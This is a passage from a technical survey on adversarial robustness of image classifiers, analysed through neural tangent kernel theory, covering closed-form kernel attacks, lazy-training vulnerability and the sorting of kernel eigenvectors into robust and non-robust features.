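The adversarially trained classifier still uses the narrow direction, but much less, and it gives up eight points of clean accuracy for far more robustness. Its gradient is also closer to the line between the two class means, at an angle of 49 degrees instead of 76. Ilyas and colleagues prove a version of this for the least favourable means. They offer this as a reason the gradients of robust image classifiers look more meaningful to people, which Tsipras and colleagues had observed.

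### Why a network can learn from perturbations

The Gaussian model does not cover the relabelling experiments, in which a second network learns from the first one's perturbations. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki supplied a theory for simple networks. In Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, they studied two classes, a network with one hidden layer, very long training, and training images that are nearly perpendicular to each other as lists of pixels. Earlier work had shown that such a network classifies by the sign of $w\cdot z$ for an input $z$, with

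$$w=\sum_{k}\lambda_k\,y_k\,x_k,$$

where the $\lambda_k$ are positive numbers. The vector $w$ is a weighted sum of all the training images, with a plus sign for one class and a minus sign for the other. The best perturbation of length $\epsilon$ towards a target label $t_n=\pm1$ is therefore $\epsilon\,t_n\,w/\|w\|$. It may look like noise, but it is a faint copy of that sum.

Now train a second network on the perturbed images with the labels $t_n$. If these images are nearly perpendicular too, the second network classifies by a vector $w'$ of the same form, with its own positive numbers $\lambda'_n$:

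$$w'=\sum_n\lambda'_n\,t_n\Big(x_n+\epsilon\,t_n\frac{w}{\|w\|}\Big)=\sum_n\lambda'_n\,t_n\,x_n+\epsilon\Big(\sum_n\lambda'_n\Big)\frac{w}{\|w\|}.$$

The label $t_n$ appears twice in the perturbation term, and $t_n^2=1$, so every perturbation pushes $w'$ in the direction of $w$. With random targets, the images themselves are added with random signs and largely cancel. Kumano and colleagues prove that, with enough images and dimensions, the perturbation term outweighs the image term for most inputs, so the second network classifies them as the first does. The exceptions are inputs that closely resemble a few training images and have little in common with the rest.

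With reversed labels, which correspond to the fixed-target set, the images no longer cancel. Their sum points roughly along $-w$ and is about as large as the perturbation term. To show that the second network still succeeds, Kumano and colleagues assume that each image is the sum of a robust and a non-robust part, and that a standard network uses only the latter. So for the more important of the two experiments, the proof assumes much of what Ilyas and colleagues wanted to establish. Requiring the images to be nearly perpendicular also forces the budget to shrink as the training set grows, which does not happen in practice.

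The experiments went beyond the theory by using deep networks. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to a Euclidean norm of 0.5, the networks reached 77.1% accuracy with random targets and 42.8% with fixed targets. Other networks were trained on pure noise with added perturbations, so that no natural image could contribute. They reached 28% on MNIST and 30% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, but only 10% on CIFAR-10, which is no better than guessing.

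The same team dropped the condition on the images in Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*. They allow any data, any budget and perturbations from a single gradient step, and in exchange they need a wide network in the lazy regime. For the simplest loss they consider, the perturbation of an image $x_n$ points along

$$\frac{T}{N}\sum_{k=1}^N y_k\,\Phi(x_n,x_k)\,x_k+\text{a remainder},$$

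where $T$ is the training time, $N$ is the number of images and $\Phi$ is a positive number that grows with the similarity of two images. The perturbation is again a sum of training images, but those most similar to $x_n$ now count for more. The first network's prediction is approximately proportional to

$$\hat f(z)=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N y_n\,\Phi(x_n,z)\,(x_n\cdot z).$$

This is a kernel machine, and its kernel $\Phi(x,z)\,(x\cdot z)$ is the part of the neural tangent kernel that comes from the hidden layer's weights.

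The second network has a similar approximate formula $\hat g$. With random targets, the two networks give an input the same label with high probability if $\hat f$ is not too close to zero, $\hat g$ is not too close to zero, and the two have the same sign. The third condition is a strong one because it nearly assumes the conclusion, but the result does reduce a question about two trained networks to one about two explicit sums over the training data. Kumano and colleagues show that the signs agree when an input is consistently more similar to the training images of one class than to those of the other. More input dimensions always make the first two conditions easier to meet, whereas a larger budget, more images or longer training help only up to a point.

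In tests on artificial data with 100 dimensions, a width of about 100 units was enough for the two networks to agree. The theorem covers only two-layer networks, whose perturbations are combinations of raw training images. A deep network can also respond to patterns that no such combination contains.

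## Predicting a network's adversarial examples from its kernel before training

In the lazy regime, the architecture and the training data determine how the trained network's output responds to each pixel, so anyone who has both can compute an attack before training starts. Tsilivis and Kempe derived a closed formula for adversarial perturbations against networks of infinite width. Kumano and colleagues approximate the perturbations against a wide two-layer network by sums over its training images.

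### The perturbation in closed form

After training for a time $t$, an infinitely wide network predicts, as derived in the background section,

$$f_t(x)=\Theta(x,X)^\top\,c_t,\qquad c_t=\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\big(I-e^{-\eta\,\Theta(X,X)\,t}\big)\,Y.$$

The input $x$ appears only in the first factor, so the gradient with respect to the input is

$$\nabla_x f_t(x)=\sum_{i=1}^n c_{t,i}\,\nabla_x\Theta(x,x_i).$$

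The vector $\nabla_x\Theta(x,x_i)$ measures how fast the similarity between $x$ and training image $x_i$ changes with each pixel of $x$. The number $c_{t,i}$ is that training image's weight in the prediction. It depends on the labels, the similarities among the training images, and the training time, but not on $x$, so an attacker needs to compute it only once.

An attack needs the gradient of a loss. Tsilivis and Kempe pass the output through the sigmoid $s(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$, which turns it into a probability for the label $+1$, and use the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. Its gradient is

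$$\nabla_x L=\Big(s(f_t(x))-\frac{1+y}{2}\Big)\,\nabla_x f_t(x).$$

Since $s$ lies strictly between 0 and 1, the bracket is negative when $y=+1$ and positive when $y=-1$. FGSM uses only signs, so the size of the bracket drops out:

$$\tilde x=x-\epsilon\,y\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x f_t(x)\big).$$

The attack lowers the output when the label is $+1$ and raises it when the label is $-1$. Tsilivis and Kempe also derived perturbations for more than two classes. They also derived some directly from a Taylor expansion of the output, but this made little difference in practice.

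The two-point example from the background section had weights $2$ and $-2$ and predicted 0.8 for a new input. Suppose that raising one pixel of this input increases its similarity to the positive point at a rate of 0.3 and to the negative point at a rate of 0.5. The output then changes at a rate of $2(0.3)-2(0.5)=-0.4$. If the correct label is $+1$, the attacker raises this pixel to lower the output, even though this also makes the input more similar to the positive point. With 100 pixels whose rates have size 0.4, moving each by 0.02 in the direction that lowers the output reduces it by about 0.8, enough to bring it to zero.

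For a two-layer network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, the kernel has a short formula when only the hidden layer trains:

$$\Theta(x,x')=\Big(\frac12-\frac{\theta}{2\pi}\Big)\,x^\top x',$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two inputs. The bracket is the probability that a random hidden unit is active on both. The gradient of this kernel is a combination of $x'$ and $x$, so $\nabla_x f_t(x)$ is a weighted sum of the training images plus a multiple of the input itself. This agrees with the form that Kumano and colleagues found.

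### The test on trained networks

Real networks have a finite width and learn in finite steps, so the formula only approximates them. Tsilivis and Kempe trained two-layer ReLU networks of width 1,000 and 10,000, each with three random seeds, on the ten MNIST digits and on 5,000 cars and 5,000 planes from CIFAR-10. They froze the output weights at random signs and trained the hidden layer on the squared error for 100,000 epochs, with a learning rate of 0.01 and the whole training set at every step. The large width and small learning rate keep the networks close to the lazy regime.

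During training, they measured the cosine similarity between each network's loss gradient and the one from the kernel formula. It is 1 when two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. To convert epochs to the formula's time $t$, they matched epoch 1,000 to a value of $t$ by hand and assumed that the two were proportional throughout training. The comparison therefore has one adjustable number, which could not by itself produce agreement across hundreds or thousands of pixels.

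The gradients aligned strongly throughout training on both data sets. Tsilivis and Kempe attacked each network with one-step perturbations computed from either the network or the kernel, with budgets of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. Both attacks lowered accuracy by similar amounts at every stage, and by the end of training both reduced it to 0%. The final 0% is weak evidence for the formula, because a rough approximation of the gradient might also reduce accuracy to 0% at these budgets. The aligned gradients and the matching accuracy earlier in training are stronger evidence.

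This method requires only the training data and the architecture, whereas attackers normally need a model's weights, many queries to it, or a substitute model they train themselves. C.-H. Yuan and S.-H. Wu had already used the same closed-form prediction to alter training images so that a network trained on them performs poorly on ordinary images. Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, report that attacks based on tangent kernels transfer well between models, although adversarial training and simple image transformations weaken Yuan and Wu's attack. Kernel calculations can therefore help attack networks that the kernel does not exactly describe, at least when the attacker can alter the training data.

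Tsilivis and Kempe ran a narrower test, using shallow, very wide networks trained with small learning rates on two small image problems. They call for a deeper study across architectures, kernels and data sets.

### Shared weaknesses and transfer

The gradients of networks with different seeds were very similar and clustered around the kernel's gradient. Because the kernel formula contains no random weights, the directions these networks share must come from the architecture and the data rather than from each network's random initialization.

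The formula depends on both, so it does not separate those two causes. It also does not show whether the weak directions help predict the label. Answering that requires splitting the prediction into kernel features.

The shared gradient is one explanation for why adversarial examples transfer, since a perturbation computed on one network will work on another that has nearly the same gradient at that image. Tsilivis and Kempe showed this for networks of the same architecture. They did not test networks of different depths, but they suggest the result might extend to them because the kernel of a fully connected network is a fairly simple function of the kernel for a network with one fewer layer.

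Results from practical networks support this account less well. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared the image regions to which different classifiers are sensitive under attack. The similarity was near zero when either classifier had undergone standard training, but consistently positive between adversarially trained classifiers, even with different architectures. PGD attacks also transferred weakly, except among adversarially trained classifiers. If standard training led practical networks with different architectures to nearly the same gradient, the similarity between standard classifiers should also have been high.

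### A single gradient step against lazy networks

Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022) proved in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* that a large class of lazy networks is vulnerable to adversarial examples. They consider two-layer ReLU networks with $m$ hidden units, scaled by $1/\sqrt m$ as in the background section, on inputs of length 1 with $d$ pixels. The output weights are random signs, and the entries of each hidden weight vector $w_s$ start as independent Gaussian draws with standard deviation 1. They call the network lazy if training moves each $w_s$ by at most $C_0/\sqrt m$, for some constant $C_0$.

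For any given input, with high probability over the starting weights, one step along the gradient changes the prediction of every network in this region. The step has a Euclidean length of order $1/\sqrt d$. For a 784-pixel image, $1/\sqrt d$ is 3.6% of the input's length. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues had proved the same for untrained networks in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021).

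A linear function $w^\top x$ with $d$ independent standard Gaussian weights shows why such a short step is enough. On an input of length 1, the positive and negative terms mostly cancel, and the output typically has size 1. The gradient is $w$, whose length is about $\sqrt d$, or 28 for 784 pixels, so a step of length 1/28 in the direction $-w$ lowers the output by 1. A wide ReLU network is nearly linear over such a short step, so it behaves similarly.

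Lazy training leaves this steepness in place. If each hidden weight vector stays within $C_0/\sqrt m$ of its initial value, the output changes by at most a constant, and only about $\sqrt m$ of the $m$ hidden units switch on or off at a given input. Wang and colleagues show that the gradient still has norm at least $\sqrt d/4$. Their proof does not depend on the training algorithm, so it also covers adversarial training that keeps the weights within this distance. For any data distribution on the unit sphere, robust accuracy is at most 10% against perturbations of order $1/\sqrt d$, up to logarithmic factors. Earlier work proved that networks within this distance of initialisation can generalise well, so high clean accuracy does not protect them.

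The proof requires a width of at least $d^{2.4}$ and at most a constant times $e^{d^{0.24}}$. For an image with $d = 784$ pixels, $d^{2.4}$ is about 8.8 million and $e^{d^{0.24}}$ is about 140. If the constant were 1, a width could satisfy both bounds only for inputs with roughly three million pixels or more. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the result holds for ordinary images.

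Wang and colleagues trained networks of width 1,000 to 100,000 to tell handwritten zeros from ones, using images resized to $d$ pixels, with $d$ between 25 and 784. They stopped training if any hidden weight vector left the lazy region. Test error was below 1% in every case, and the smallest step that changed a prediction shrank roughly as $1/\sqrt d$, as in the theorem.

They then tried adversarial training, moving the weights back into the region after each step. With a width of 1,000 and $C_0=10$, robust accuracy fell sharply to zero once the budget slightly exceeded $5/\sqrt d$, which is 0.18 for full-size images. Another test used full-size images and a budget of 0.2, and varied how far the weight vectors could move. Robust accuracy was close to zero when the limit was just under about $25/\sqrt m$, but with a slightly higher limit, adversarial training produced networks that PGD could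 not fool at all. At width 1,000 that distance is 0.79, while a hidden weight vector starts with a length of about 28, so changing each unit by less than 3% was enough to make robustness possible on this easy task.

*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) interprets the theorem as a sign that robustness may be incompatible with lazy training in general. The proof does not establish this in general, because the steep gradient comes from large random starting weights, and a network can train lazily without them.

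### The part that comes from the starting weights

Wang and colleagues trace the vulnerability to random starting weights, whereas Tsilivis and Kempe found weak directions that do not depend on them. Both can be right, because the two groups measured different parts of the trained function. If $f_0$ is the network's output before training, a lazy network that has trained to the end computes

$$f(x)=\Theta(x,X)^\top\Theta(X,X)^{-1}Y+\Big[f_0(x)-\Theta(x,X)^\top\Theta(X,X)^{-1}f_0(X)\Big].$$

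The first term is the kernel prediction, which at large width is the same for every seed. The bracket is the random term from the background section, which vanishes on the training images but generally not on others. Tsilivis and Kempe subtracted $f_0$ from each network's output before taking any measurements, because the kernel formula leaves it out. The agreement they found across seeds is therefore in what the networks learned. The proof by Wang and colleagues relies on the gradient of $f_0$.

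The function a network computes at initialization is unlikely to explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. When images have many pixels, two networks with independent initial weights have nearly perpendicular input gradients at initialization, so an adversarial step against one network hardly affects the other.

The effect of the starting function depends on the size of the initial weights. Tsilivis and Kempe drew their weights with a standard deviation of 0.01, a hundredth of the value that Wang and colleagues used. Even so, an attack on one of their untrained CIFAR-10 networks could shift the output by about 0.5. The output's slope with respect to each of the 3,072 pixel values is about 0.0056 on average, and an attack can move each value by 0.031, so the small shifts add up. The labels have size 1, so the total shift is not negligible, and the claim that starting weights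 do not cause vulnerability holds only for the learned part of the function.

Dohmatob and Bietti (2022), in *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes*, tried to measure the two parts separately. In their model, a network with quadratic units learns a quadratic target function from unlimited data. They measure sensitivity by the average squared length of the gradient. Without the starting function, the linearised network is on average no more sensitive than the target. They state that including the starting function adds sensitivity but leaves the test error unchanged. This cannot be true for wide networks in their model, because these have zero test error and so must match the target function and its gradient. The starting function can add sensitivity only if training leaves some of it in place, as happens between the training points when data are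 limited.

### Random features and even activations

If a network's output is zero before training, its initial function adds nothing to the trained one. In *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023) studied two such models and asked whether enough parameters make them robust. They define the sensitivity at a test input $z$ as $\|z\|\,\|\nabla_z f(z)\|$. If the sensitivity is 10, changing the input by 1% of its length can change the output by about 0.1. They call a model robust if its sensitivity stays bounded as the data set and the number of pixels grow.

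Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved that if a model with $p$ parameters fits $N$ noisy labels on $d$-pixel inputs, its sensitivity is at least about $\sqrt{Nd/p}$. Robustness therefore needs roughly $Nd$ parameters, or 47 million for the 60,000 training images of MNIST. Their theorem does not show that this many parameters are enough.

A random-feature model is a two-layer network that trains only its output weights and leaves its hidden weights at their random starting values. Bombari and colleagues prove that its sensitivity is at least of order $N^{1/6}$, where $N$ is the number of training points, no matter how many hidden units it has. The bound grows slowly, since it takes 64 times as many training points to double it.

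The theorem requires that the labels contain independent noise, that the model fit them exactly, and that the number of hidden units be much larger than both $N$ and $d$. The activation, the non-linear function in each hidden unit, must be smooth, and its average slope over Gaussian inputs must not be zero. The number of training points must also be well below $d^{3/2}$, which is about 22,000 for MNIST-sized images, so the theorem does not cover the full MNIST training set.

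The noise condition matters most for explaining where adversarial examples come from. The lower bound is proportional to the standard deviation of the noise and does not depend on the true labels, so it is zero when the labels are clean. The vulnerability in this proof comes from interpolating noise, which predicts nothing about new images. This mechanism differs from reliance on useful non-robust features, and a real network could have both.

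For the NTK, Bombari and colleagues obtain the opposite result. They take a two-layer network with an even activation, meaning one that gives the same value for $u$ and $-u$, such as $u^2$. The network is the difference of two identical copies, so its output starts at zero. They linearise it around its starting weights and train it until it fits every label. If each copy has $k$ hidden units, there are $p=2dk$ parameters, and when $k$ is at least of the order of $N$, the sensitivity is at most of order

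$$\log k\,\sqrt{\frac{Nd}{p}}.$$

The model becomes robust once $p$ exceeds $Nd$ by a little more than a logarithmic factor, even if the labels are noisy. Apart from the logarithmic factor, this matches the lower bound of Bubeck and Sellke. A network with a fixed tangent kernel can therefore be robust.

In experiments on artificial data and on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10, the sensitivity of the NTK model with the activation $u^2$ kept falling as Bombari and colleagues added hidden units. With $\tanh$, which is not even, the sensitivity levelled off, and on artificial data it did so at about ten times the value for $u^2$. They conjecture that an even activation may be essential for robustness. The theorem does not apply to the ReLU networks of Tsilivis and Kempe or of Wang and colleagues, because ReLU is not even either.

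The positive result has two further limits. The proof holds only if $k$ grows no faster than $d$, and robustness requires $k$ to be larger than $N$, so there can be at most about as many training images as there are values in each image. CIFAR-10 far exceeds this limit, with 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each. An even activation also makes the linearised network give $x$ and $-x$ the same output, so it cannot learn any linear rule. The theorem bounds such a network's sensitivity but not its test error, so it does not show that a lazy network can be both robust and accurate.

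## Sorting a kernel's eigenvectors into robust and non-robust features

The closed-form attack shows which way to move each pixel, but not which patterns the attack disturbs. To find those patterns, Tsilivis and Kempe split the prediction of a fully trained kernel machine into one function for each eigenvector of the Gram matrix. Each function is a feature, so they could directly measure its accuracy on clean images and under attack. Ilyas and colleagues had to infer which features a network uses by training a second network.

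### One function for each eigenvector

In the lazy regime, the prediction is a sum over the eigenvectors $v_i$ of the Gram matrix, each of length 1. At the end of training, the expansion from the background section becomes

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^n f^{(i)}(x),\qquad f^{(i)}(x)=\frac{v_i^\top Y}{\lambda_i}\;\Theta(x,X)^\top v_i.$$

The functions $f^{(i)}$ are the kernel features. The value of $f^{(i)}$ at $x$ is the sum of the similarities between $x$ and all the training images, weighted by the entries of $v_i$, then multiplied by $v_i^\top Y$ and divided by the eigenvalue. The factor $v_i^\top Y$ measures how well the eigenvector matches the labels.

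On training image $j$, the weighted sum is $\lambda_i v_{ij}$, where $v_{ij}$ is the eigenvector's entry for that image. The eigenvalue cancels, so the feature outputs $(v_i^\top Y)\,v_{ij}$. If the labels are $\pm1$, the values of $(v_i^\top Y)^2$ add up to $n$ across all features, so $(v_i^\top Y)^2/n$ is the share of the training labels that feature $i$ accounts for.

Because the prediction is a sum, so is its gradient with respect to the pixels. Tsilivis and Kempe show that the gradient of the cross-entropy loss splits in the same way:

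$$\nabla_x L(f(x),y)=\sum_{i=1}^n\alpha_i\,\nabla_x L(f^{(i)}(x),y),\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{s(f(x))-\frac{1+y}{2}}{s(f^{(i)}(x))-\frac{1+y}{2}},$$

where $s$ is the sigmoid function. Each $\alpha_i$ is positive, because its numerator and denominator always have the same sign. The direction that harms the whole model is thus a weighted sum of the directions that harm each feature.

A one-step perturbation with limited Euclidean length is a multiple of the gradient, so it splits exactly into contributions from each feature. FGSM keeps only the sign of the total gradient at each pixel, so its perturbation is not the sum of the perturbations it would give for each feature separately.

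### Two training points

An example with two training points shows what a small eigenvalue does. Suppose the points have labels $+1$ and $-1$, and each has similarity 2 to itself and 1 to the other. The Gram matrix has one eigenvector that gives both points the same value, with eigenvalue $2+1=3$, and another that gives them opposite values, with eigenvalue $2-1=1$.

The labels are opposite, so the first eigenvector contributes nothing. The second is $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, and its product with the labels is $\sqrt2$. If $k_1$ and $k_2$ are a new input's similarities to the two points, the prediction is

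$$f(x)=\frac{\sqrt2}{1}\cdot\frac{k_1-k_2}{\sqrt2}=k_1-k_2.$$

If the mutual similarity rises to 1.9, the second eigenvalue falls to $2-1.9=0.1$, and the prediction becomes $10(k_1-k_2)$. The prediction is now ten times as sensitive to a given change in $k_1-k_2$, and the network learns it ten times as slowly because the error decays at the rate $\eta\lambda$.

| Mutual similarity | Eigenvalue | Prediction | Error left at $\eta t=1$ | Slope for a linear kernel |
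|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $k_1-k_2$ | 37% | 1.41 |
| 1.9 | 0.1 | $10(k_1-k_2)$ | 90% | 4.47 |

The last column gives the length of the gradient when the kernel is the ordinary inner product. This length grows by a factor of only 3.2, because $k_1$ and $k_2$ also become more alike as the two points move together. The distance between the points falls from 1.41 to 0.45, and the prediction still changes from $+1$ to $-1$ over that distance. The smallest change that brings either point to the boundary therefore falls from 0.71 to 0.22.

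The factor of ten does not change the sign of the prediction, since $k_1-k_2$ and $10(k_1-k_2)$ always have the same sign. Dividing by a small eigenvalue makes a feature contribute more to the gradient of the whole model, but the feature itself is easy to flip because it has to separate inputs that are close together.

### Measuring the features

Tsilivis and Kempe used the exact kernels of infinitely wide networks, which a software library called Neural Tangents can compute. They studied fully connected networks of one to five layers and convolutional networks of one and two layers. The training images were 10,000 MNIST digits and 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, half of them cars and half planes. (The main text of their paper gives 50,000 for MNIST, but the supplement, which contains most of the plots, gives 10,000.)

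A feature's usefulness here is its accuracy on held-out images, and its robustness is its accuracy on the same images after FGSM perturbs each one against that feature alone. The perturbation budgets were 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. A plot of the 100 features with the largest eigenvalues shows robustness on one axis and usefulness on the other.

The features with the very largest eigenvalues tended to be robust. Many of the others predicted the label better than chance on clean images but had almost no accuracy under attack, so they were useful but non-robust. For a given data set, the plots were similar across architectures.

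Tsilivis and Kempe also visualized the features by plotting each one's gradient with respect to an image's pixels. For a photograph of a car, the first five features looked much the same under all seven kernels. The fourth seemed to represent the dominant colour, and the fifth seemed to pick out horizontal edges. The useful non-robust features looked like random noise. Some came early in the spectrum, the list of eigenvalues from largest to smallest, and others much later.

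These results give more direct evidence for non-robust features than the relabelling experiments do, because the fragile functions are explicit terms in the model's prediction and each one predicts the labels of new images. Earlier work had shown this explicitly only for simple linear models.

They also suggest why robustness can fall while accuracy rises during standard training. A lazy network learns the features with large eigenvalues first, so it starts with mostly robust features and adds non-robust ones later. This order depends on the data, and on some artificial data sets the non-robust features come first.

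The plots do not show how much of the model's vulnerability comes from the fragile features, because each feature appears as one point whether it accounts for 10% of the training labels or 0.01%. Measuring this would require the size of each feature's term in the loss gradient, which follows from the formula above but is not plotted.

### How far to trust the sorting

**Training labels.** The eigenvectors depend only on the images, but the labels determine each feature's sign and size. With two classes, a feature's accuracy depends only on its sign, which determines which side counts as "car". If the labels were random, $v_i^\top Y$ would typically have size 1. With 10,000 images, a feature that accounts for 1% of the labels has $v_i^\top Y=\pm10$, far more than expected by chance. A feature that accounts for 0.01% has a value of about 1, so its sign could easily be due to chance in the training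 set.

With ten classes the labels matter more, because $v_i^\top Y$ is then a list of ten numbers, one per digit. The feature multiplies this fixed list by a single number that depends on the image. It predicts the digit with the largest entry if that number is positive and the digit with the smallest entry if it is negative. A single kernel feature can therefore predict only two of the ten digits, and its accuracy on MNIST cannot be much above 20%. This makes the MNIST plots harder to read, since 15% accuracy is already quite good for a single feature.

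A feature predicts one class when it is positive and the other when it is negative. The first eigenvector is often nearly constant, as Jacot and colleagues found on MNIST digits, so the resulting feature gives almost every image the same label. Such a feature is hard to flip but not useful, since its accuracy on a balanced two-class task is about 50% with or without an attack.

If two eigenvalues are equal, any rotation of their eigenvectors within the plane they span is equally valid. The sum of the two features stays the same, but the individual features change, and so can their accuracy and robustness. Very close eigenvalues cause almost the same problem, because a small change in the training set can rotate the eigenvectors. Measuring features with neighbouring eigenvalues as a group would avoid this.

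One successful one-step attack is enough to prove that a feature is non-robust. The robustness figures for the other features are upper limits, and PGD, which takes several steps, might lower some of them.

Tsilivis and Kempe drew coloured boxes on their plots to mark the regions of useful and robust features, but they call these boxes arbitrary, and their threshold for robustness is low. They plotted only the top 1% of the features, so the plots can show a trend among these features but not how they compare with the other 9,900.

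The agreement between architectures is weaker evidence than agreement between seven independent kernels would be. Five of the seven are fully connected, and Cagnetta and colleagues cite a proof that fully connected networks of different depths are essentially the same method in the infinite-width limit. The plots for convolutional kernels cover only cars and planes. Tsilivis and Kempe used fairly simple models because the derivatives of larger kernels take a lot of computation.

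Ordinary networks do not stay in the lazy regime, so their features may differ from those of the kernel at the start of training. In *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, Lin (2025) tested whether kernel eigenvectors still pick out meaningful features in trained networks outside that regime. One test used a small network that had learned to add two numbers modulo 29. Researchers already know that such a network solves the problem by representing the two inputs as sine and cosine waves, then combining these into waves of the inputs' sum and difference.

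The trained network's tangent kernel had two blocks of 56 eigenvectors, each followed by a sharp drop in eigenvalue. The first block matched the waves of the inputs, and the second matched the waves of the sum and difference. On a scale where 28 is a perfect match, the second block scored 26.5 for the waves of the sum, while random vectors scored 1.8. Lin also found that the leading eigenvectors of Gemma-3-270M, a small language model, matched grammatical features better than the same number of principal components of its activations did.

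This supports using eigenvectors to find what a network has learned, though Lin did not measure robustness. The second block matched the waves of the sum only weakly before training and much better afterwards, so an analysis of the initial kernel alone would have missed these features. The same could happen with image classifiers.

### Robust features that people would not choose

Tsilivis and Kempe say that the robust features at the top of the spectrum match human expectations. This does not hold for every data set. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, used the same definition of a feature to study shortcuts, patterns that predict the label only in the training set.

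Lim and colleagues plotted the gradients of the kernel features for two-layer convolutional networks. In one of their data sets, the task is to tell the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9, and a patch of 3 by 3 pixels appears in the corner of 95% of the training images in the first group and 5% of those in the second. In another, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and 95% of the training images show the bird against the matching background. The features with large eigenvalues responded to the patch in the digit images and to the background in the bird images.

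Their theory explains this for linear networks, whose kernel is proportional to the inner product of two images. Suppose that the images form Gaussian clusters whose means are perpendicular to each other. Cluster $k$ contains a fraction $\pi_k$ of the data and has mean $\mu_k$, and $\bar\sigma^2$ is the average variance within the clusters. The direction of $\mu_k$ then has eigenvalue $\lambda_k$, and the trained network gives it a weight of size $|w_k|$:

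$$\lambda_k=\bar\sigma^2+\pi_k\|\mu_k\|^2,\qquad |w_k|=\frac{\pi_k\|\mu_k\|}{\bar\sigma^2+\pi_k\|\mu_k\|^2}.$$

For example, suppose all the means have length 1 and $\bar\sigma^2 = 0.5$. A cluster with 45% of the data then has eigenvalue 0.95 and weight 0.47, while a cluster with 5% has eigenvalue 0.55 and weight 0.09. If most waterbirds appear in front of water, the direction of that large cluster has a large eigenvalue and influences the trained network much more than the direction of the rare waterbirds on land. If the variance $\bar\sigma^2$ were only 0.001, the two weights would be 1.00 and 0.98, so the imbalance after training comes from the spread within the clusters.

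Lim and colleagues also tested a pretrained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, on the bird photographs and on a set of celebrity portraits. They compared the true labels of 500 training images with shortcut labels, which they chose by looking at the network's mistakes. The shortcut labels aligned better with the leading eigenvectors of the empirical NTK. This is less surprising given that they had picked the shortcut labels to match the network's predictions.

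They did not run adversarial attacks, but features of this kind may well be robust, because an attacker limited to small perturbations cannot erase a clearly visible patch or replace a lake with a forest. The colour feature that Tsilivis and Kempe found could be another example, since many planes appear against a blue sky. A large eigenvalue indicates a pattern that is widespread in the training images and hard to alter, whether or not a person would use it to recognise the object.

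### Keeping only the robust features

If fragile features cause the vulnerability, removing them from the prediction might leave a robust classifier. Tsilivis and Kempe tested this with their five fully connected kernels. They ranked the features by their accuracy under FGSM on held-out images, then summed the $r$ most robust ones, with their original eigenvalues, to form a new prediction. They increased $r$ step by step, up to about 15 or 30, and attacked each reduced model with FGSM and with ten steps of PGD. They computed some perturbations using the reduced model and others using the full kernel.

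On cars and planes, keeping the most robust features gave some robustness, which peaked at one value of $r$ and declined beyond it. The clean and robust accuracies in these plots range from roughly 50% to 85%. A classifier that always predicts "car" gets 50% on this task under any attack, so only accuracy above 50% is a real gain.

The method failed on MNIST, where no choice of $r$ gave a model that was both reasonably accurate and robust. Such a model is possible at the budget of 0.3, since the adversarially trained networks of Mądry and colleagues kept more than 89% accuracy at that budget.

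One reason is that robust features do not always add up to a robust classifier. Suppose two features have values $1$ and $-0.8$ on an image with label $+1$. Their sum is $0.2$, so a classifier that adds them is right. An attack that lowers each feature by $0.15$ changes them to $0.85$ and $-0.95$. Neither feature has changed sign, but the sum is now $-0.1$ and the classifier is wrong. The problem is probably worse with ten classes, where each feature can tell apart only two digits and an accurate classifier has to combine many of them.

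In this test, Tsilivis and Kempe added features in a fixed order and did not refit the features' weights, so a different selection or different weights might have worked better. They conclude that the robust features of standard models are probably not enough for robust classification, at least for the models they studied.

This is consistent with the experiment on robustified images, in which standard training produced a partly robust network. Ilyas and colleagues took the features for those images from an adversarially trained network, whereas Tsilivis and Kempe could choose only among the features of a kernel that comes from standard training. The control that used a standard network's features also gave almost no robustness.

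Both results can hold if the images contain robust patterns that do not match any single eigenvector of the standard kernel. A robust function could then be a particular mixture of many kernel features, some of them fragile on their own, and a method that only keeps or drops whole features would not find it. Adversarial training can find such functions because it changes the kernel.

### A bound on the fragility of each feature

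Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Feature Inference*, set out to prove that the robust features lie at the top of the spectrum. They assume that the kernel's gradient with respect to the image does not change too abruptly. For a perturbation $\delta$ within the budget, they show that

$$\big|f^{(i)}(x+\delta)-f^{(i)}(x)\big|\le\frac{\text{constant}}{\lambda_i}.$$

The proof expands the feature around $x$ and uses the factor $1/\lambda_i$ in the feature's definition. The result was checked with a linear model on 1,000 artificial 100-dimensional inputs, in which one dimension had slightly larger variance than the rest. Features with larger eigenvalues changed less under perturbation.

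This does not prove what Tsilivis and Kempe observed. They measured whether a feature keeps the correct sign under attack, and the factor $1/\lambda_i$ has no effect on the sign. A feature with a small eigenvalue could have large outputs that change a lot without changing sign. The bound is also only an upper limit, so it does not show that features with small eigenvalues are fragile.

A short calculation gives a result about the sign. Let $\phi(x)$ be the description of an image whose inner products give the kernel. Then $\Theta(x,X)^\top v_i$ is the inner product of $\phi(x)$ with the vector $\sum_j v_{ij}\,\phi(x_j)$, which has length $\sqrt{\lambda_i}$. On training image $j$ this inner product equals $\lambda_i v_{ij}$, so an attack can reverse its sign only if

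$$\|\phi(x_j+\delta)-\phi(x_j)\|\ge\sqrt{\lambda_i}\,|v_{ij}|.$$

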